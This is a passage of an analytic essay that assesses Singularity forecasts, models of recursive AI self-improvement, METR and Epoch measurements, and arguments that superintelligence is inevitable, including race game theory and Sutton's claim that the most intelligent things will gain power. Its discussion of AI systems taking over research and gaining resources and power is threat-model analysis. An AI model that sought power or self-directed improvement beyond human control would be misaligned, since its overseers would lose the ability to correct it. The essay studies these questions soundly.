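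Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion, and Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, has 57 billion. He also found that an S-curve fitted the past growth of the American economy about three times better than an exponential, and inferred that growth would slow steadily from 2013. Instead, the economy grew slightly faster over the next ten years than over the previous ten, though the earlier decade included the financial crisis.

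Modis also underestimated how far internet use would spread. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared that the boom years were over and that significant growth outside the United States and Europe was a couple of decades away. In his 2012 chapter, he put the ceiling for American use at 72% of the population, a level it has since passed. He expected the share of people online in the rest of the world to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He allowed for further growth later, once poorer countries had built more infrastructure, but by 2022 the actual share was about twice his ceiling.

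Other people fitted S-curves to the internet's growth and got very different answers. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014), an article on a technology analyst's website, fitted a logistic curve to worldwide internet use, which had reached 35% at the end of 2012, and predicted saturation in 2030 or later. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026), from the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, suggests that much of the internet is now probably in the flattening phase. Modis was probably right that internet use follows an S-curve, but he put the ceiling far too low.

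### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Computing speed gives a fairer test of Kurzweil than milestones do, because engineers can measure it. In 2001 he fitted the twentieth-century data with this formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

speed = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 would buy about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. He estimated that the human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that make 200 calculations a second). The formula predicts that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. He also expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and they did so on the standard test in 2013, which is a good result for a forecast made twelve years earlier.

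The prediction for $1,000 was less accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, or about $1,000 in 2001 money. It performs about 83 trillion standard calculations a second, roughly 1/240 of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. If we count the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that many AI programs can use, it reaches about 1/30 of that figure.

From 2.5 billion to 83 trillion is about 15 doublings in 22 years, or one every 18 months. A straight-line extrapolation from 2000 would have been wrong by a much larger factor than Kurzweil was. But under his formula, the doubling time should have shrunk from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. Computing kept growing exponentially, but without the second level of acceleration he expected from rising investment.

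The human genome is Kurzweil's best example of why exponential thinking matters. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it. At that speed, the whole genome would have taken them 10,000 years, but if the speed doubled every year, it would have taken a little over 13. The project was planned to last 15 years and finished slightly early.

Kurzweil's predictions have been less accurate where progress depended on more than speed and cost. In 2005 he predicted that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works, and they don't. He thought that copying the brain's design was the most promising way to write software with human abilities, but AI developers made most of their recent progress by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. He was therefore largely wrong about how capable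 AI would be developed, even to the extent that he predicted its timing correctly.

Some of his predictions are hard to score. He said computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that if he didn't mean this literally, he was claiming little more than that digital devices would get smarter, smaller and more popular. The article concludes that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost unfalsifiable.

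Kurzweil's two most famous dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, are still ahead, and he kept both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The first is unusually easy to check, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The rules give each of three judges two hours with every candidate, a much harder test than the short chats in which today's systems already fool many people. The 2045 date will be harder to judge, because Kurzweil thinks only people who have not enhanced themselves will experience the Singularity as a rupture.

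If a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for predicting the date decades in advance. But a successful forecast doesn't prove the theory behind it. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses quite well while believing that the Sun went round the Earth. People who think AI will level off in the 2030s could have expected the same result in 2029, as could people who noticed how much money companies were spending on it. A five-year miss wouldn't refute exponential growth either, since Kurzweil may just have underestimated how much computing a human-level mind requires.

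## When and how fast: what forecasts and measurements support

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity combines three predictions: that superintelligence will arrive, that it will arrive by about 2045, and that progress will become explosive on the way. Someone could be confident of the first without accepting the other two. Superintelligence might arrive in 2035 after steady progress, or in 2150 after a sudden explosion. AI research might also speed up tenfold for a few years and then stall before producing superintelligence. The inevitability premise covers only the first prediction, and the acceleration premise covers the other two.

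### What happens when research effort doubles

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, but he did not say how much better. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in 2010 in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He argued that, if nothing prevents it, we will build human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He expected this to lead soon to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

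Chalmers's argument assumes that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, intelligence grows tenfold in about 25 generations. In support, he pointed out that a small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can make a large difference to what people design.

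In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion requires growth to stay very fast while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude. The comparison with Turing covers only a small part of that range. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.

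His other main example comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put about 18 times as much effort into research.

Economists often express the balance between these forces as r, the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last, but with twice as many researchers it takes only about 0.7 times as long. If r is ½, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last,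 so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 16 years | 512 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 1 year | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 16 days |

If r stayed at 2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. But physical limits would eventually push r below 1, so the practical question is how much AI would improve before then.

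Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but r can still be above 1, as it was for semiconductors. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. Better chips did not produce more chip designers, so chip progress didn't explode. For the American economy as a whole, r is well below 1, because the number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s and productivity by only 1 or 2%. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work than the last.

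Thorstad's argument also doesn't rule out superintelligence. He calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But that pace would still produce superintelligence within a generation. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends only a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. That claim is compatible with Thorstad's view that machines won't quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than us.

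In most of these models, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at some date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. With some other equations, growth overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. Ord argues that growth can reach infinity only if the time between AI generations shrinks toward zero.

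This makes a mathematical singularity less likely, but it is not very reassuring. Suppose each generation takes three months to build, and the first doubles performance, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. Performance never becomes infinite, but after two years it is about 69 billion times higher.

### What the current measurements show

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 it has risen steadily by about 14 points a year, which is fast but not accelerating.

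The scale has no natural unit, so points are easier to understand in terms of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model gains about 6.5 points each time the computing power used to train it grows by a factor of 2.7. With unchanged methods, developers would therefore need roughly nine times as much computing power each year to gain 14 points a year. They actually improved their methods and bought more chips, whereas an explosion driven by software alone would have to continue without the extra chips.

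METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, times skilled humans on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that this "time horizon" at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three since 2024. In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer tell how quickly the best models are improving.

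A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is five doublings beyond 16 hours. Models will reach that length in mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every three months, or in early 2029 if it doubles every seven months. Chan and colleagues tentatively give mid-2028 for AI research projects lasting several months. All these dates are for models that fail half the time, and they assume that the trend continues and that METR's tasks resemble real research, where the goal is often unclear.

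Anthropic has a more direct measure, the share of its research and development that AI does by itself with only broad human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but such a large rise probably reflects a real change.

The share of work AI does not show how much faster the work gets. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go about 35% faster. At 80% it would go five times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast. A small remainder that only people can do may therefore affect the overall speed more than all the work AI has already taken over.

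### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI can keep accelerating its own progress, without more human researchers or computing power, if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

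To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff estimate is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

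This conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, but they also cite estimates of 10 and 2.5. If their other assumptions are unchanged, a factor of 10 lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. A factor of 2.5 raises the threshold to about 18%. The evidence therefore favours "not yet", but not strongly.

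Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, focus more on what would happen if AI did all the research. They cite estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimates are very uncertain, and only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. If r stayed near the average of these estimates and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

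That calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, although researchers often duplicate each other's work. If doubling their number exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take almost two years instead. More importantly, software would have to become about 360 times as efficient on the same hardware before progress was ten times as fast, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

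The estimates of r may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on having more chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it might if small experiments can show what will work at a large scale.

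A newer model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates two kinds of progress that a single number combines. AI systems have to become able to do more kinds of research task, because no number of first-year computer science students could replace a leading AI researcher. They also have to get more done with the same computing power. If only their efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do limit progress, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same computing power over more and more work.

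Tadepalli estimates returns separately for progress in capability and in efficiency, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers and leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training. His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate the strength of the loop so far, while he asks what would eventually happen if recent trends continued.

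In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that those trends can continue. He accepts that AI systems now improve parts of the software they run on, but says this is very different from sustaining their own improvement without human direction. Today's systems pursue objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or genetics.

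If Klainerman is right, people will still have to do some essential part of AI research, and their speed will limit the pace of the whole. In Tadepalli's model, people also always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks quickly enough. The two disagree mainly about whether AI will take over the hardest tasks. But Klainerman's examples are major scientific revolutions, and much of the recent progress in AI came from more ordinary improvements to data, algorithms and code.

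### Altman's singularity

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Elon Musk had been saying the same since January. A month before the podcast, Altman had predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2026). So he presumably didn't mean that AI had already done so.

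Altman may have meant something more gradual. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls Altman's 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", which described a transformation in which each new ability soon becomes routine. This differs from all three older senses of "singularity". Good's intelligence explosion requires a self-sustaining loop of improvement, and the best available estimate is that we don't have one yet. Vinge's horizon would make forecasting pointless, and Kurzweil's merger with machines would alter human minds.

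The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no, on the grounds that AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter. Altman could accept this and still call the present a singularity in his gradual sense. But it is hard to think of any evidence against a singularity that begins while life still seems normal. His remark shows what he expects, and he is well placed to know what OpenAI is building, but it doesn't show that an explosion has started.

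### Comparing the forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI differ partly because the forecasters answered different questions. In late 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two should happen at about the same time, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

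The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, defines AGI by lists of tests instead. The list for its easier question includes a Turing test and a classic video game, and the list for its harder one also requires the system to assemble a model car.

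| Forecast | People asked | Event | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
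| Metaculus, easier question | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes a list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | The list includes physical assembly | October 2032 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. Judging by recent test results, the institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2023 survey predates most of the progress described above, so it is weak evidence of what researchers expect now.

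None of these questions is about superintelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Grace and colleagues' finding that the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Many researchers therefore expected human-level AI but doubted that explosive growth would follow quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even then, progress would slow down if r is below 1.

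In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the most detailed fast scenario. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In an April 2026 update, the group estimated that METR's horizon doubles every four to four and a half months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Bengio, says that by 2030 progress might level off, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

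The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to reorganise them around it. Some later evidence supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine-tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

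But slow adoption elsewhere doesn't necessarily slow AI research, because an AI company can immediately use a new model to help build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become extraordinarily good at making software faster without becoming superintelligent, because it might not get much better at other work, such as running a hospital.

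Even superintelligence would not transform everything at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. In its conservative scenario, AI increases research effort ten million-fold in the decade after it matches humans. But Chan and colleagues point out that new technologies also need physical experiments, materials and sometimes regulatory approval, which faster thinking may not speed up much.

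### What the forecasters take for granted

Many of these forecasts depend on conditions that people can easily leave out when they quote the dates. Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. They also asked when machines would be able to do the work, not when anyone would use them for it. Each step of Chalmers's argument depends on the absence of "defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Chan and colleagues' calculation assumes that developers put every improvement back into research as fast as is technically feasible.

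These are reasonable ways to study what technology might do, but they can't support the inevitability premise, because a forecast that assumes nobody stops AI research can't show that nobody is able to stop it. Some developers did pause training in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration even if it were technically possible.

The fast scenario in *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading company races ahead and one in which the people overseeing it vote to slow down. So even some of the forecasters who expect superintelligence soonest think that decisions could change the result.

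Some forecasts are meant to take human choices into account. Metaculus users are supposed to allow for laws, wars and changes of mind when they give a date, and so were the institute's experts when they gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. These forecasts are better evidence of what will happen than those that leave human choices out. But they don't show that the outcome is inevitable, just as a doctor who predicts that a patient will go on smoking isn't saying that he is unable to quit.

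Disagreement about dates is also not evidence against eventual arrival, since someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2116 both expect it to arrive. It is more relevant that the institute's median expert gave a 20% chance that there would be no agreed AGI before 2100. But that figure combines several possibilities, since AGI might be impossible, people might prevent it, or it might arrive later.

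## Whether anyone could stop it: the arguments for inevitability

People who say that nobody can stop superintelligence may mean that it will arrive whatever anyone does, that it will arrive if research continues, or that no single company or government could prevent it. The first claim is by far the strongest, because the other two leave open the possibility of prevention. If superintelligence depends on continued research, people could prevent it by stopping the research. If no single company or government could prevent it, enough of them might still do so together, just as many drivers could prevent a traffic jam by staying at home even though one driver could not.

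The inevitability premise sounds like a claim that the singularity will happen whatever anyone does, as an eclipse will. Most of the arguments for it support only a weaker claim, either that the singularity will happen unless people intervene or that no one can prevent it by acting alone.

### Whether technology follows a fixed path

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they steer it. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) describes a "naive" version in which technology develops solely through an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. If that were true, trying to stop superintelligence would be futile.

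In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a milder claim, that technologies have to come in a certain order, so no society could reach nuclear power before it had mastered electricity. One reason is that inventors can use only what people already know. Another is that they need other industries to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in ancient times, but a useful one required large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble making a piston fit.

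Heilbroner was more cautious about whether each technology brings its own kind of society, and recommended a "soft determinism". Factories need managers, and workers who keep fixed hours, but the Soviet Union and the United States both had factories. He was confident that computers would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he couldn't say whether those people would work under capitalism or communism.

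Even a fixed order doesn't guarantee that the next stage will come. Students must take the second year of a degree before the third, but many leave after the second. Heilbroner's determinism is also conditional. He limited his claim to societies interested in developing technology, and he thought the rewards a society offers partly determine where technology advances.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, objects that people choose whether to have a technology at all, and then how to design it. They do not always choose the most efficient machine. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, and McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was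 gone.

A determinist can reply that episodes like this make little difference over a century, because people eventually adopt the more efficient machines. McCormick's foundry is too small a case to settle that. According to a set of university course notes, *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, Winner rejects determinism as too sweeping. He thinks people usually take up new ways of living without much care, which he calls "somnambulism", or sleepwalking. On this view, they could have chosen differently if they had paid attention.

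### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, as worded in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, is that we will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". An earlier wording on the EA Forum covered only "all important basic capabilities", which is easier to believe because physics presumably allows some machines that people may never want, such as one that paints the Moon green.

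The conjecture is substantive because it denies that any important technology is permanently too hard for us to find. It applies naturally to superintelligence. Human brains show that matter can think at the human level, even on about 20 watts and inside a skull that has to fit through a birth canal, so it would be surprising if physics allowed nothing better.

The condition is ambiguous, however. If it refers to research in general, it would still hold under a worldwide ban on AI research, because other research would go on. The conjecture would then still predict superintelligence, perhaps because advances in neuroscience and chip design eventually made it easy enough for someone to build in secret. If the condition refers to research on the technology in question, it would fail under a lasting ban, and the conjecture would predict nothing. Only the first reading supports the inevitability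 premise, and it requires evidence that a ban could not last.

The conjecture also leaves open when each technology will arrive, and in what order. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect us from them. For example, even if a vaccine and an engineered virus were both bound to come, it would be better to have the vaccine first.

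### Inventions made more than once

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the same patent office, each describing a telephone. Without Bell, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time. Heilbroner took the many cases of simultaneous invention as evidence that inventors work along a common frontier of knowledge, where anyone who reaches it can take the next step.

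He also pointed to inventions that arrive in clusters, quoting the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Gilfillan asked how inventions could arrive in such groups if each had no outside cause. This supports Vinge's idea that if one route to superhuman intelligence fails, another may work.

But shared demand, as well as shared knowledge, may cause simultaneous invention. Governments paid for several methods of preparing uranium during the Second World War because they wanted a bomb. Bell and Gray were both trying to improve the telegraph, which was a profitable business. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no particular inventor was necessary, but if the money or the demand had disappeared, it would have disappeared for every inventor.

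Heilbroner admitted that "simultaneity" is an impressionistic idea, and one of his own examples shows that simultaneous invention doesn't ensure a technology's success. Interchangeable parts, which let a factory assemble a gun or a clock from any set of standard pieces, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed to take root in either country because there was too little interest from the government or the market. They succeeded in America, where labour was expensive and the government supported their development.

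Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out everything that nobody invented. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples that blindfolded people pick at random. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, about 368 apples will be reached for by nobody, 368 by one person, and 264 by two or more. More than 40% of the apples found would have several claimants, so someone who looked only at those apples might conclude that every apple was bound to be found, even though over a third would still be on the tree.

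But if new people reached for the same 1,000 places every day, only about seven apples would be left after five days. The completion conjecture is a similar claim about technology, and it also depends on people continuing to try.

### Thousands of sensible steps

In a 2001 interview with Edge, Kurzweil said he expected people to keep developing AI. He argued that each small improvement makes business sense, that a company that stopped improving would fail, and that enough improvements add up to human-level AI. He also compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, since objections can block at most one route.

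Kurzweil's main example of a detour, from stem cell research, is a good one. In 2001 people were arguing about research that destroyed human embryos to obtain stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. Kurzweil predicted that scientists would avoid the controversy by making the cells from skin. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned mouse skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 it did the same with human skin cells.

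Kurzweil also claimed that no such debate had held up any of these technologies "for one week". That became hard to maintain a few months after the interview, when President Bush restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells. Finding another way to obtain the cells got around the objection because most objectors opposed only the destruction of embryos. People who object to superintelligence object to the result itself, so another way of reaching it will not satisfy them.

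The premise about failing companies holds for one company at a time. Kurzweil was probably right that Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker of the day, could not stop on its own. A chemical company that pays to clean its waste while its competitors dump theirs in the river may go out of business. If a law makes all of them clean their waste, none loses business to the others by doing so. Kurzweil's argument therefore leaves open whether a government could stop all of its companies, or several governments all of theirs.

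A defender of inevitability can answer that a law has to forbid something in particular, and no single step looks dangerous enough to forbid because each new model is only somewhat better than the last. This is a real difficulty, but lawmakers routinely deal with it. Towns set speed limits of 30 miles an hour, for example, even though nothing changes abruptly at that speed. Some steps in AI are also no longer small. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes them easier to notice than a minor software improvement.

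### The race as a game

Vinge thought governments would fail as well. He argued that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it, so anyone who gives it up falls behind those who don't. He concluded that a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first", and that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result.

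He applied the same reasoning to safety. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

We can test the argument with a game in which two states each choose whether to hold back or race to build superintelligence. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a state. The game has two versions, and racing carries a special danger only in the second.

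| Choices | Payoffs without danger | Payoffs with danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1.5 each |

If racing carries no danger, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Vinge describes this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

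Once the danger is counted, the best choice depends on what the other state does. A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because a payoff of 3 is better than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because 1.5 is better than 1. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race. Vinge's governments "in deadly fear" would be in this version of the game, so they would go on only if they also distrusted each other.

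The trust they need can be calculated from p, the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back earns 1 + 2p on average and racing earns 1.5 + 0.5p, so holding back is better when p is above one-third. If a lone racer also endangers the state that holds back, lowering that state's payoff from 1 to 0.5, p has to be above one-half. Anything that lets each state check on the other, such as inspections of data centres, can therefore change the outcome without changing what either state wants.

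Restraint depends on both states believing in the danger. If one thinks the danger is imaginary, it will act on the first set of payoffs and race whatever the other does. The other state, knowing this, will race as well. Trust is also harder with more participants. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

Even in the version without danger, states can sometimes cooperate if they play repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. A state that cheats gains 1 in the round when it races alone, then loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. Holding back is the better choice if the state expects more than one later round on average. If the cheating stays secret for five rounds, the state gains 5 before the losses begin, so quick detection is important.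 And if superintelligence gave the winner a decisive lead, there might be no later rounds in which to punish cheating. This is the best reason to think that Vinge's argument applies more strongly to superintelligence than to ordinary weapons.

Verification would also become harder over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 400 in five years. An agreement that covered only the largest data centres would then miss it. Governments could lower the limit every year or control the supply of advanced chips, but they would have to keep doing so indefinitely. Delaying superintelligence by a decade is therefore much easier than preventing it for ever.

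### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards), has given a shorter argument. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four premises.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
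2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so we will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks today's large language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate people and do not learn from their own experience. So even if progress with current methods stopped, he could still expect succession in the long run. His conclusion covers both machines replacing humans and humans improving themselves with machines, and he says the results could be good or bad.

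His first premise is plainly true, but people can agree about one thing without agreeing about how to run the world. Governments that detest each other still deliver each other's letters. That is an easy case, since a country gains little by refusing, and agreements to give up something valuable are harder to keep. But such agreements don't require a world government, and one on superintelligence would need to include only the countries and companies able to build it or supply the parts. For years the Dutch company ASML has been the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If more countries learn to make such machines, an agreement will need more members.

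The second premise, like the completion conjecture, depends on research continuing. It may also be stronger than Sutton needs, because people can build things they don't understand. Engineers used steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Developers might reach superintelligence the same way, so his argument could hold even if nobody ever understood how intelligence works.

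The third premise assumes most of what Sutton has to prove, which is that people will not stop. He could support the premise with Vinge's argument about competition, but that argument depends on the payoffs and on how much the rivals trust each other.

The fourth premise is plausible if we compare species. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends largely on what humans decide. Within our own species, intelligence is less closely tied to power. Very clever people often work for less clever ones, because elections, property law and armies also determine who has power. Sutton can reply that the gap between us and a superintelligence might be more like the gap between us and chimpanzees, whom our property laws do little to protect.

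The machine's goals also matter. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". By that definition, a more intelligent machine would be better at gaining power if power helped it reach its goals. Chess programs have been better than every human player for about two decades, but they try only to win games, not to gain money or power. A system with broader goals and control of bank accounts and factories could behave very differently. Whether such systems exist depends on what developers build and how much control people give the machines.

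Near the end of the interview with Patel, Sutton suggested that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable. If the most intelligent things gain power regardless of what people want, the change will be imposed on anyone who objects to it.

### A forecast that helps itself come true

In the version of the game with danger, a state should race once it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. If a respected institute convinced each government that the other would almost certainly race, both would race, and if it convinced each that the other would almost certainly hold back, both would hold back. Either forecast would come true because the governments believed it, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the outcome was inevitable.

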